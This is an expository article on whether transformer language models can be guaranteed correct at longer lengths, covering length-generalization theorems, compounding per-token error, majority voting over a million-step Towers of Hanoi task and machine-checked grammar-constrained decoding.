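accept  := always and equal
```

The program's answer is the value of `accept` at the last position. These checks are the same as in the earlier bracket tests, except for the limit of four.

This program has depth two because it counts the results of other counts. It computes `always` by counting the positions where `bounded` is false and checking that there are none, and `bounded` depends on the counts `open` and `close`. The depth of a program corresponds to the number of layers in a transformer. C-RASP programs recognise the same languages as transformers that round all their numbers to a fixed precision except during the attention calculation.

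According to Yang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that an idealised learner eventually generalizes to all lengths on exactly the languages that C-RASP can define. "Eventually" means that some training length is enough, but the theorem gives no way to find it.

### Why no formula gives a safe length

Yang and colleagues prove that for C-RASP there is no general way to find out whether correctness on short inputs carries over to longer ones. No computable function of program size bounds the length complexity from above, even for programs of depth two. Given the result by Chen and colleagues, they only need to show that equivalence of C-RASP programs is undecidable.

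They first reduce equivalence to emptiness, the question of whether a program accepts any string. Given programs P and Q, one can write a third program that accepts a string when exactly one of P and Q does. P and Q are equivalent if and only if this third program accepts nothing. Emptiness also reduces to equivalence, because a program accepts nothing if and only if it is equivalent to one that always rejects.

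They then show that emptiness is undecidable by encoding equations as programs. A string represents a number by how often a letter occurs in it. To check that x + y = z, a program can simply compare the counts of the three letters. Multiplication is harder because C-RASP can add and compare counts but can't multiply them. The solution is to make the string carry the working. This string encodes 2 × 3 = 6, with spaces added for readability:

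`xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY`

The capital letters are extra symbols for bookkeeping. The program checks the order of the letters and makes two comparisons. At every `y`, it checks that the number of `z`'s minus the number of `Z`'s equals the number of `x`'s. At every `Y`, it checks that there are as many `z`'s as `Z`'s, so that this difference is zero when the next block starts. Each `y` therefore comes with as many `z`'s as there are `x`'s, so the number of `z`'s is the number of `x`'s times the number of `y`'s.

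Any polynomial equation in whole numbers breaks down into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. The full program requires one segment of the string for each step and checks that each variable occurs the same number of times in every segment. It accepts some string if and only if the original equation has a solution. Since no program can decide whether such equations have solutions, no program can decide emptiness for C-RASP, and the length complexity has no computable bound.

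For any formula for a safe test length, there are two C-RASP programs that agree on every string up to the length it gives and differ on a longer one. The same is true of two-layer transformers that don't round during attention. A safe length may still be provable for a particular pair of programs, but no method works for every pair.

Chen and colleagues had proved computable bounds for some C-RASP programs with one and two layers. The results don't conflict, because Chen and colleagues' two-layer programs can't compare counts with added constants, such as the 4 in `open − close ≤ 4`. Yang and colleagues show that without these constants, such programs can't recognise brackets of any limited nesting depth, so the earlier two-layer bound doesn't cover even this simple example.

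### Rounding makes a bound possible

Real computers also round during attention. When a head spreads its attention over very many positions, the weight on each can round to zero, so the transformer can only count up to some threshold. Yang and colleagues prove that the length complexity of these fixed-precision transformers is at most exponential in the precision, the vector dimension and the number of layers.

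The proof translates a transformer into a formula of temporal logic whose basic operator means "this was true at some earlier position". The formula can be exponentially larger than the transformer. But if any string satisfies such a formula, then some string of length at most polynomial in the formula's size also satisfies it. Applying this to the condition "exactly one of the two transformers accepts" gives the bound.

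In the worst case, the input length up to which a transformer must be checked grows at least exponentially with the number of bits in its numbers. A one-layer transformer with p-bit numbers can recognise strings with at least 2^p a's. It rejects every string shorter than 2^p, so checking those strings can't distinguish it from a transformer that rejects everything. The two first differ at length 65,536 for 16-bit numbers and at more than four billion for 32-bit numbers.

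The table collects these bounds. Chen and colleagues proved those for automata, grammars and restricted C-RASP programs, and Yang and colleagues proved the others.

| Class of hypotheses | Measure of size | Sufficient length of agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finite automata | c states | 2c − 2 |
| Context-free grammars | Length of the description | No computable bound |
| C-RASP, one layer, restricted | Largest constant T | Proportional to T² |
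| C-RASP, two layers, restricted | T and the number K of first-layer heads | T to a power proportional to K |
| C-RASP, two or more layers | Length of the program | No computable bound |
| Fixed-precision transformers | Bits p, dimension d, layers L | 2^poly(p, d, L) |

### An automaton that never goes back

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* is the source of the earlier result that two fixed-precision transformers agree on every input if they agree on all inputs up to some computable length. In it, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn derive an explicit value for this length, C, from the two transformers' dimensions. Their transformers output a list of numbers at every position, as a language model does when it scores possible next tokens.

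The argument uses an automaton that reads a string and records whether the two transformers have disagreed so far. The output of a fixed-precision transformer without positional codes depends only on what has occurred earlier in the text and how often, up to a threshold. This information never shrinks, so the automaton can never return to a state it has left. This limits the number of times it can change state, and C is an upper bound on that number.

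Suppose the transformers disagree on some string, and take the shortest such string. Every symbol must change the automaton's state, because otherwise deleting that symbol would give a shorter string on which they still disagree. The string therefore has at most C symbols. For example, suppose one transformer requires an `a` at the start and a `b` later, while the other also requires an `a` after that `b`. They disagree on `aaabbb`, but the repeated letters don't change the state, and deleting them leaves `ab`, on which the transformers still disagree.

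The same property rules out the bracket example, because an automaton for nested brackets has to return to its earlier state after a bracket opens and closes, which these automata can't do. Henry and colleagues note that no fixed-precision transformer of this kind can recognise nested brackets correctly at every length, even when the nesting depth is limited, so each one makes a mistake on some longer string however well it does on short ones. Yang and colleagues' counting program avoids this limit only because C-RASP can compare counts of any size.

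### How large is C?

C is the smaller of two numbers. For two transformers of the same size, they are

C₀ = 2rLD · F^(h+1) + 1

C₁ = (rL + V choose V)

Here L is the number of layers, D the vector dimension, h the dimension of each attention head, V the vocabulary size, and F the number of values a stored number can take. An attention sum with r equal positive terms always overflows, so r limits how far a head can count.

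With 16-bit numbers and heads of dimension 64, the factor F^(h+1) is 65,536⁶⁵, or about 10³¹³. With 50 layers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, C₁ is about 10³⁴² even if r is 2, its lowest possible value. So C is more than 10³¹³ for a model of realistic size. Henry and colleagues give no value for a realistic model, but describe the constants as extremely large for models trained at full precision. They leave open whether models with very low-precision numbers could have useful bounds.

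The theorem supplies the missing inductive step, but the base case is hard to check even when C is small, because the theorem requires agreement on every string up to that length. For a four-layer transformer with two symbols and r = 16, C₁ is only 2,145, but there are about 10⁶⁴⁶ strings up to that length, too many for anyone to check.

### Testing random strings instead

Henry and colleagues also prove a version that tolerates some errors. Suppose two transformers disagree on at most a fraction ε of uniformly random strings of length up to K. If K is large enough, roughly the vocabulary size times C + log(1/ε), they disagree on less than a fraction 3ε of such strings up to any greater length.

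This works because a random string eventually drives the automaton into a state it can't leave. In every other state, at least one symbol moves it on, so each random symbol does so with probability at least 1/V. After enough symbols, the automaton has almost certainly stopped changing state, and more text can't affect whether the transformers have disagreed.

It also explains why a few long examples can be more useful than many short ones. Suppose an automaton reads strings of two symbols and has to change state 20 times before the relevant behaviour appears. At each step, one symbol moves it on and the other leaves it where it is. Strings shorter than 20 symbols never produce the behaviour, however many there are. At length 20, every symbol has to be the right one, which happens in about one string in a million. At length 40, more than half of all strings produce the behaviour, so doubling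 the length reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of more than 500,000.

This version is weak because it uses uniformly random strings. Only 1.6% of bracket strings of length 20 are balanced, so a recogniser that rejects every string is right 98.4% of the time. Random sequences of tokens from a real vocabulary almost never resemble prose or code. Henry and colleagues extend their results to some other distributions, such as those where every symbol has a minimum probability at each step, but the required length then depends on that minimum.

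They tested their predictions by training small transformers, with one to six layers, on three kinds of task. The first was to detect whether a string had switched between a's and b's a certain number of times, and the second was to detect whether every letter of the alphabet had appeared. The third was to list which letters had followed the current letter earlier in the string. Standard training lengths ranged from 37 to 292 symbols, and the tests used strings up to five times as long. They kept only models that made no mistakes on their training data.

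For the same total number of training symbols, fewer but longer strings usually gave better results, as the theory predicts. More complex tasks needed longer strings and more of them. The size of the trained model mattered less than the theory suggests. But these experiments used ordinary 32-bit numbers, for which C is far greater than any of the training lengths, so the theorem does not guarantee that any of the trained models is correct at all lengths.

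### What trained models do on longer inputs

Yang and colleagues recount early experiments on addition, done in 2021 with models of 50 million to 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Models trained on 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers did carry over to 60 digits, and beyond a certain point more data made little difference. In later experiments on formal languages, small transformers generalized from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, but Yang and colleagues report that performance always degrades once the strings are long enough.

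Theory can now predict fairly well which tasks transformers will generalize on to longer inputs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether transformers should generalize on a given regular language, meaning one that a finite automaton can recognise. Its predictions matched trained transformers better than earlier classifications did. Trained transformers do generalize to longer strings of brackets when the nesting depth is limited. But a prediction that transformers tend to generalize on a kind of task doesn't guarantee that any particular trained model will be correct on longer inputs.

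One reason models fail on longer inputs is that a smaller share of the possible weight settings is exactly correct. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) calculate the share of a one-layer transformer's possible settings that solves a task perfectly at length n. For a task called FIRST, this share doesn't shrink towards zero as n grows. For deciding which of two symbols is in the majority, it shrinks in proportion to 1/(n log n), and for a lookup task called INDEX, in proportion to 1/n³. At ten times the length, the share for INDEX is about a thousand times smaller, so most settings that are perfect at the shorter length make errors at the longer one. Zhu and Chiang used this analysis to modify the model. At ten times the training length, the modified model's accuracy on the lookup task was 85%, compared with 60% for the original.

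Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined the internal states of models that handle inputs somewhat longer than those they trained on but fail on much longer ones. The models were looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more steps of computation on longer inputs. In one task, models trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens had to follow a chain of links from one entity to the next. In one type of model, the correct intermediate entity was still readable from the internal state at every step when the input had 15 tokens. With 30 tokens, accuracy on steps 12 to 19 was only 5.5%, but it rose to 83.6% when Liang and colleagues replaced the model's internal state with the one from a 20-token version of the same input. The model could thus carry out the steps, but the longer input had degraded the state it needed for them.

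Another task is to repeatedly multiply a number by a given value, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. If the multiplier is 10, the result depends only on the previous number's remainder after division by 5, so much of the earlier calculation is irrelevant. Models could get the final answer right on long inputs even though most of the early intermediate values were hardly detectable inside them. Correct answers, even on inputs longer than those in training, are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the intended rule.

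### The learners in the theorems are idealised

Chen and colleagues study a learner that receives every string up to a certain length, with the correct answer, and returns the simplest hypothesis that fits. In the worst case, no learner can succeed with shorter strings, but finding the simplest hypothesis is often computationally infeasible. Henry and colleagues study one learner that picks any transformer that fits the data perfectly, and another that picks one of these at random. Real training, by contrast, adjusts weights gradually, may not fit the data perfectly, and favours some solutions over others in ways that nobody can yet describe in general.

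Yang and colleagues argue that if even a perfect learner sometimes needs impossibly long strings, ordinary training can't be guaranteed to do better. This negative result concerns the worst case, so training may still do well with much shorter strings on a particular task. The positive result, about agreement up to length C, holds for any two transformers of the right kind, however they were trained. But its proof covers only transformers without positional codes or normalisation layers, both of which are common in real language models. Henry and colleagues extend the bound to heads that only see a window of recent tokens, though this makes C larger, and they leave positional codes to future work.

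The result also compares the trained model with a second fixed-precision transformer that is already correct at every length. It may be possible to construct one for a small formal language, but nobody has one for writing working programs or truthful prose, so the comparison can't be made for those tasks.

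## Can reliability at each step be chained into a guarantee for a whole output?

Structural induction requires every step to preserve the property being proved. A language model's steps preserve it only with some probability, so the natural substitute is to find a lower bound on that probability for each step and multiply the bounds.

Call a partial output correct if it is a viable prefix, one that can still be completed to meet the specification. Suppose that after any correct prefix, the next token ruins it with probability at most ε. The chance that the first t + 1 tokens are all fine is a sum over the correct prefixes of length t. Each one contributes its own probability times the chance that the next token is fine, which is at least 1 − ε. The sum is therefore at least 1 − ε times the chance that the first t tokens were fine. Starting from the empty prefix and repeating this n times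 gives

P(n correct steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

where the end token counts as one of the steps. The argument doesn't assume that errors are independent. Some prefixes may be riskier than others, and an awkward choice early on may make later errors likelier, as long as the risk never exceeds ε after any correct prefix the model can reach. With ε = 0.001, the bound for 1,000 tokens is 37%. To get 99%, ε has to be about 0.00001.

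### An average is not enough

Tests measure an average error rate over a set of prefixes, which is not the quantity in this premise. Suppose a model errs on 0.1% of the correct prefixes in a test set. It could be right every time on 99.8% of them and wrong half the time on the other 0.2%. If each of its 1,000-token outputs passes through ten such hard prefixes, the probability that an output is entirely correct is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A 0.1% error rate at every token would give 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

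Average error rates are enough to calculate the exact probability that a whole output is correct, if they are measured at each position over the model's own runs that have been correct so far. The probability is the product of (1 − e_t) over all positions t, where e_t is the error rate at position t. But standard tests usually pool all positions and take their prefixes from human-written text, while a model in use continues its own text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured the effect of this difference and found that accumulated error grew with the square of the length, as expected if an error at one step tends to cause errors at later steps. Perplexity, a standard per-step average of how badly a model predicts real text, did not reflect this growth.

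The union bound has a weaker premise. Let u_t be the share of all runs with an error at position t. Then

P(at least one error) ≤ u₁ + u₂ + … + u_n

however the errors are related. This needs only one number per position, measured on the system as people actually use it. If each u_t is 0.00001, at most 1% of 1,000-token outputs contain an error. If each is 0.001, the sum is 1 and the bound is worthless. No better bound is possible from these numbers alone, because a system that puts exactly one error in every output, at a random position, has an error rate of 0.001 everywhere and is never right. The chain-rule premise fails for this system, since a run with 999 correct tokens is certain to go wrong on the last one.

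Anyone who can spot errors in whole outputs can get a statistical guarantee directly by counting the bad outputs in a sample. The union bound is more useful when outputs are too long to sample often but single steps take little effort to check.

### Stopping is a property where the premise can be proved

The same calculation shows that generation ends if the end token has probability at least ε > 0 after every prefix. The chance of running past n tokens is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, the chance of running past 10,000 tokens is less than 1 in 20,000. More steps make stopping more likely because it takes only one end token, whereas a correct output needs every step to succeed.

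A fixed ε is more than is necessary. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, call a model tight if it stops with probability 1, and give an exact test. Take the end token's average probability at each step, among runs that have not yet ended. The model is tight if and only if these probabilities add up to infinity or one of them equals 1. So the end probability may shrink towards zero, but not too fast:

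| End probability at step t | Chance of running past n tokens | Chance of never stopping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε | (1 − ε)ⁿ | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1/(n + 1) | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)) | 1/2 |

In the second row, the chance of continuing past step n is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1), which simplifies to 1/(n + 1). That model stops with probability 1, yet its average output length is infinite. In the last row, the end token is available at every step, but the output still has a 1/2 chance of never ending.

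Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers and a softmax output is tight, meaning its output ends with probability 1. The layers are continuous functions and attention only averages vectors, so the internal vectors stay within fixed bounds. The probability of stopping at each step therefore never falls below some fixed ε > 0. Recurrent networks whose internal values can grow without limit may not be tight. In one example in the paper, the output has about a 30% chance of never ending.

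This theorem covers all outputs of a trained network and requires no testing, but the ε it provides can be extremely small. If all scores lie between −20 and 20 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the guaranteed probability of the end token at each step is about 4 × 10⁻²³, and the bound would allow half of all runs to exceed 10²² tokens. The proof also relies on softmax never giving a probability of zero, so it doesn't cover sparse alternatives to softmax or computers that round the end token's probability down to zero.

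Truncated decoding can break the guarantee too. Du and colleagues describe a tiny model that, after the letter `a`, writes another `a` with probability 0.7, writes `b` with probability 0.2 and ends with probability 0.1. Sampling from it stops with probability 1, but greedy decoding writes `a` forever. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general result. It constructs a model that stops with probability 1 under plain sampling but never stops under any decoding method that excludes even just the least likely token at each step, because the end token always ranks last.

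Decoding has also failed to stop in practice. Welleck and colleagues gave the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the first ten tokens of Wikipedia passages and decoded greedily. About 38% of the continuations had not ended after 500 tokens. With smaller recurrent networks and a limit of 1,500 tokens, greedy decoding failed to stop in 12% of cases for one type of network and 1.5% for another. Top-k and top-p sampling failed to stop in at most about 0.1% of cases, and plain sampling never did.

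Keeping the end token in the allowed set at every step repairs top-k and top-p sampling. Its probability is then at least as high as under plain sampling, so the theorem applies again. For greedy decoding, Welleck and colleagues changed the model so that the end token's probability rises at every step until it ranks first. This removed all of GPT-2's runaway outputs but raised its perplexity from 20.9 to 27.3.

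### Must errors grow with length?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun (2024) used the same formula in *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture, to argue that language models are "doomed". If each token has probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which LeCun called "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun repeated the argument in September 2025. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%.

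Miranda accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions: that e is constant, that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. LeCun has also called independence a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). But the argument works without independence. If the chance of a fatal token is at least e after every correct prefix, the chain-rule calculation with the inequality reversed gives a success probability of at most (1 − e)ⁿ. The argument therefore depends on whether that chance stays above some fixed positive value as the text gets longer.

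For some properties it does. After any correct prefix of a bracket string, either the end token or a closing bracket would be an error that no continuation can repair. A softmax transformer gives both of them some minimum probability, for the same reason that it always stops. Under plain sampling, LeCun's conclusion is therefore true for brackets as n goes to infinity. But that minimum may be as low as the 4 × 10⁻²³ above, which would be too small to matter for any text that people will ever generate. At practical lengths, the size of e is an empirical question. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that a constant rate of 1% is hard to reconcile with the coherent multi-page texts that models produce.

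In the discussion thread *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a commenter whom Arbuzov and colleagues identify as the writer Gwern objected that models can reason in writing before they answer. A model may write down a wrong estimate, then correct it and give the right answer, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

Whether correction helps depends on the specification. If only the final answer has to be right, correction makes e smaller, because a slip the model can still fix doesn't rule out a correct output. If every line has to be right, correction doesn't help, because the model can't delete what it has written. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) restates the pessimistic view that the model cannot roll back an early error, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning.

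Miranda suggests modelling recovery with two states, on track and off track. If a model leaves the track with probability 1% per step and returns with probability 10%, it is on track about 91% of the time in the long run, however long the output gets. Without recovery, the probability that it is still on track after 1,000 steps is 0.004%. Miranda proposes this as a hypothesis to test, particularly for systems in which a checker rejects bad steps and the model tries again, and has not reported results.

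Another commenter in the thread replied that models have to learn correction from examples. If a model's next-token probabilities differ from those of human text by a fixed average amount, its long outputs become exponentially less like anything in the training data. A gap of 0.01 per token, in natural logarithms, grows to a factor of about 22,000 after 1,000 tokens. The internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text, so models should learn to recover from those, but it contains few examples of a scientist's mistakes and how they were fixed. Others answered that an output can be unlikely as an exact sequence and still make perfect sense. This objection seems right but limited. The calculation shows that the model's long outputs become unlike its training data, but not how often they contain errors.

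**Uneven errors.** Arbuzov and colleagues argue that only a few key tokens carry much risk. With k key tokens out of n, they estimate the probability of a correct output as

(1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

and expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context.

Concentrating errors in a few tokens improves reliability only if the number of error-prone tokens, k, grows more slowly than the output length, n. Suppose 90 of 1,000 tokens each have a 1% error rate and the rest are perfect. The output is correct with probability 40.5%, slightly less than the 40.6% from spreading the same average error evenly over all 1,000 tokens. If k stops at 90, the probability stays at 40.5% for any length, but if k remains 9% of the text, a 10,000-token output is correct with probability 0.01%. The 9% figure is a share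 of tokens at a given length, so it doesn't show that k grows more slowly than n.

Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k levels off, citing systems that discard 99% of the context with little loss of accuracy. This is evidence about which tokens a model needs to read, but a token can be wrong even if nothing later depends on it. They describe their account as a synthesis rather than a derivation, and nobody has yet measured its three quantities together on one benchmark.

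In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) takes a related approach, in which the accumulated error depends on how strongly the tokens of an output constrain one another. The error has an upper bound when these dependencies are mostly short-range, as Majumdar takes them to be in code, and a lower bound when they are dense, as in free-form writing. Occasional checks by a perfect verifier reduce the error.

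### Outvoting the errors

Methods outside the model can also reduce the error rate at each step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution almost always failed with more than five or six disks.

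Meyerson and colleagues asked the model for one move per call. Each prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. A program collected answers to the same prompt until one answer had appeared k more times than any other, then put the position from that answer into the prompt for the next move.

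Suppose there are only two candidate answers, and each vote is independently right with probability p. Any sequence of votes that the right answer wins contains some number a of wrong votes and a + k right ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins. The original is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever a is, so those are also the odds that the right answer wins:

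P(right answer wins) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of 1%, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely:

| Required lead k | Wrong decisions per step | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

With k = 4, the full task thus has about a 1% chance of failing and needs just over four votes per step. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Small steps are essential, though, because at the same error rate per move, a call that had to produce 1,000 moves would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, and the votes would rarely include even two correct answers.

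Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, after estimating error rates and costs on random steps. Its error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000, so a lead of three votes was enough. They also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or wrongly formatted, because these were more often wrong. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The result is striking, but a single perfect run is weak evidence of the system's reliability, since a system that succeeds only 5% of the time could also have produced one on its first try. Most of the confidence comes from the formula, and so depends on the formula's assumptions. The task was also favourable, because the prompt supplied the strategy and every step had one exactly defined answer.

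### Are the votes independent?

The votes at a given step are nearly independent. They are separate random samples from the same prompt, except for the first, for which the system used the model's most likely answer. The assumption that p is high at every step is doubtful. If some steps are much harder than others, errors will recur on those steps, which will look like dependence in the overall figures.

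Meyerson and colleagues looked for steps that tend to go wrong repeatedly. They ran the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. This rules out a strong tendency for errors to recur across steps in general, but a kind of step that occurs once in 100,000 would appear about ten times in the full task and still be missing from a sample of this size 90% of the time.

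The million-step run showed signs that some steps were harder than others. If the error rate had been uniform, at most one or two steps should have had errors in both of their first two votes. When Meyerson and colleagues allowed long answers and repaired bad formatting, they counted far more such steps. Discarding these suspicious answers removed some of the double errors but not all. One step took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

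A few hard steps can ruin the guarantee. Suppose the model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time at one step. With k = 4, the right answer wins the vote with probability 16%, and raising k to 10 reduces this to 2%, because voting amplifies the model's most frequent answer. Ten such steps among a million would add only 0.0006 percentage points to the average error rate, yet the chance of completing the task with k = 4 would be about 1 in 70 million. So voting, like the chain rule, needs an assumption about every step. The right answer must be the most likely one each time, by a known margin.

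Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that a quirk of one wording can't decide the outcome. This won't help when the model doesn't know a fact, since, as Arbuzov and colleagues note, every sample then tends to fail in the same way. Voting also can't supply information missing from the prompt. Majumdar proves a ceiling of this kind that no model of any size can exceed. It equals the share of the uncertainty about the desired output that the input resolves.

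If a program can check each step, as a proof checker does, the system can reject errors instead of outvoting them. If the check is sound and the system accepts only steps that pass it, ε is zero. The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ is then 1 at every length, and the argument is ordinary induction again. However, the system may fail to find a next step that passes.

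## How does blocking invalid tokens guarantee grammatical output?

In constrained decoding, a program called a checker tests every possible next token against a grammar before one is chosen. At each step, it sets the probabilities of tokens that would make the output invalid to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The decoding procedure then chooses a token as usual. Commercial providers offer this for JSON, a common data format, and for grammars that users supply.

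The checker allows an ordinary token only if the text would still be a viable prefix afterwards. It allows the end token only if the text is already a complete string of the language. A proof by induction then covers every output:

- The empty text is a viable prefix, provided that the grammar produces at least one string.
- If the text so far is a viable prefix, adding any token that the checker allows gives another viable prefix.
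- The end token can come up only after a complete string, so every finished output is grammatical.

This is the forward proof from the bracket grammar, with the checker in place of the rules. *ChopChop* (2025) defines constrained decoding in the same way for any property of strings, as a procedure that keeps the output completable at every step. The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it holds even for an untrained network. Softmax gives a blocked token zero probability if the checker sets its score to minus infinity.

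The proof needs only a sound checker, one that never allows a token it should block. If the checker is also complete, meaning it never blocks a token it should allow, generation can't get stuck. Any viable prefix has a completion, so the checker must allow the first token of that completion, or the end token if the text is already complete. With a complete checker and plain sampling, every grammatical string remains possible, although blocking tokens can distort the strings' relative probabilities.

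### Which tokens can follow "1" and "(1"?

Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2027), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, use a small grammar for sums such as `(1+2)+3`:

`E ::= A | A + E`

`A ::= N | (E)`

Here N stands for any whole number. Suppose the vocabulary contains the digits, the plus sign, the two brackets, and the longer tokens `1+` and `)+`. The checker makes these decisions:

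| Next token | After `1` | After `(1` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `2` | Allowed, giving `12` | Allowed, giving `(12` |
| `+` | Allowed | Allowed |
| `1+` | Allowed, giving `11+` | Allowed, giving `(11+` |
| `(` | Blocked | Blocked |
| `)` | Blocked | Allowed |
| `)+` | Blocked | Allowed |
| End | Allowed | Blocked |

After `1`, no bracket is open, so a closing bracket would make the output invalid whatever came next. Even if the model gave `)` a probability of 99% there, the checker would set it to zero and the model would have to write something else. After `(1`, the model can close the bracket but cannot end the output.

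### Why fast checkers are hard to build

A simple checker could add each candidate token to the text and run a parser, a program that tests whether text fits a grammar, but this is far too slow. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) timed Outlines, a tool that tests tokens one by one for this type of grammar. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, it took roughly 13 seconds per generated token. At that rate, a program of 1,000 tokens would take more than three and a half hours.

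Faster checkers do much of the work in advance, but the model's tokens don't match the units of a programming language. Most parsers rely on a lexer, which first groups characters into terminals, such as numbers, names and operators. The parser then checks only the order of the terminals. A model's token might contain a whole terminal such as `true`, a fragment such as `tru`, or two terminals such as `}]`.

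Lexers also usually take the longest match, so they read `++` as one increment operator instead of two plus signs. A lexer therefore can't determine that a terminal has ended until it reads the next character. For example, `1` may be a complete number or the start of `12`.

The parser's stack, a list of brackets and other structures still open, adds a further difficulty. It can grow without limit, so nobody can store the right decision for every possible stack in advance.

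### GreatGramma's tables

Park and colleagues' tool, GreatGramma, divides the work into two phases. The offline phase runs once for each combination of grammar and vocabulary. For every lexer state and token, GreatGramma records the terminals the token would complete, followed by one terminal that could come next. Bhat and colleagues call this sequence a head. If the lexer is partway through a number, the token `2` extends the number, so the head is `N`. The token `+` completes the number and starts a plus sign, so the head is `N +`. The tokens `)` and `(` give `N )` and `N (`.

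Many tokens share a head, so there are fewer heads than tokens. GreatGramma sorts the heads for each state of the parser:

- It always allows a head that the parser can read with an empty stack, such as `N +` at the start of a sum. Open structures further down the stack can't interfere, because the parser works only on the top of the stack.
- It always rejects a head that even a simplified parser with no stack can't read. `N (` is an example, since an opening bracket never follows a number in this grammar.
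- It leaves the remaining heads, such as `N )`, for later, because they depend on what is on the stack.

The online phase runs at every step of generation. GreatGramma looks up the tokens whose heads it always allows, then tests only the stack-dependent heads against the current stack. For example, `N )` fails after `1` because the stack is empty, but passes after `(1` because the stack contains an open bracket. GreatGramma then uses a reversed copy of the first table to turn the surviving heads back into tokens.

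Park and colleagues tested this on simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python, with vocabularies of 32,000 to about 152,000 tokens. The offline phase took 25 seconds to about 4 minutes, and the online phase took 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. SynCode, the only other tool they tested that was fast enough online, needed 9 to 54 minutes of preparation.

The tests also exposed faults in published tools. SynCode blocked valid tokens with the Go grammar. XGrammar, another widely used tool, couldn't process the Java grammar, and with Python and Go it either crashed or went into an endless loop. In theory all of these tools compute the same set of allowed tokens, so the faults were in how they computed it. Later versions may have fixed these faults, but the induction proof applies only to a sound checker.

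A known limit of GreatGramma is that its longest-match lexer reads the two closing angle brackets in the Java type `List<List<T>>` as the single operator `>>`. The Java grammar used in the tests left out such types.

### A machine-checked proof of the checker

Bhat and colleagues, who include two of GreatGramma's designers, rewrote its checker in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. They proved the Lean version sound and complete. As far as they know, this is the first machine-checked proof of a whole grammar-constrained decoding algorithm for language models.

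In the theorem, w is a sequence of tokens that forms a viable prefix, v is a candidate token, and L is the language of the grammar. text(w) is the string that the tokens in w spell out.

- The checker allows v after w if and only if there is a sequence of further tokens u such that text(wvu) is in L.
- The checker allows the end token after w if and only if text(w) is in L.

In each line, "only if" is soundness and "if" is completeness. The theorem holds for every vocabulary, lexer and parser that meet these assumptions:

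- Every single character is also a token, and no token is empty.
- The lexer never recognises an empty terminal.
- The lexer and parser have no dead states, meaning states from which they can never reach acceptance.
- The language has a universal separator, a whitespace character that ends any terminal before it, never forms part of another terminal, and makes no difference to the parser.

The completeness half of the proof starts with a grammatical text cut off at some point. The next token completes some terminals, and another terminal follows them. Together, these terminals form a head in the table, and the parser can read that head because it can read the whole text. The checker therefore allows the token. The same argument applies to every token, so the checker never blocks a grammatical text.

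Soundness is harder to prove because the proof has to construct a continuation. Suppose the checker allows a token because the parser can read one of its heads. The parser has no dead states, so some sequence of terminals leads from there to a complete text. The lexer must also be able to produce that sequence. Putting a separator after each terminal makes this possible, because it keeps neighbouring terminals from merging and the parser ignores separators. Every character is a token, so the model can write this text, and the prefix is therefore viable.

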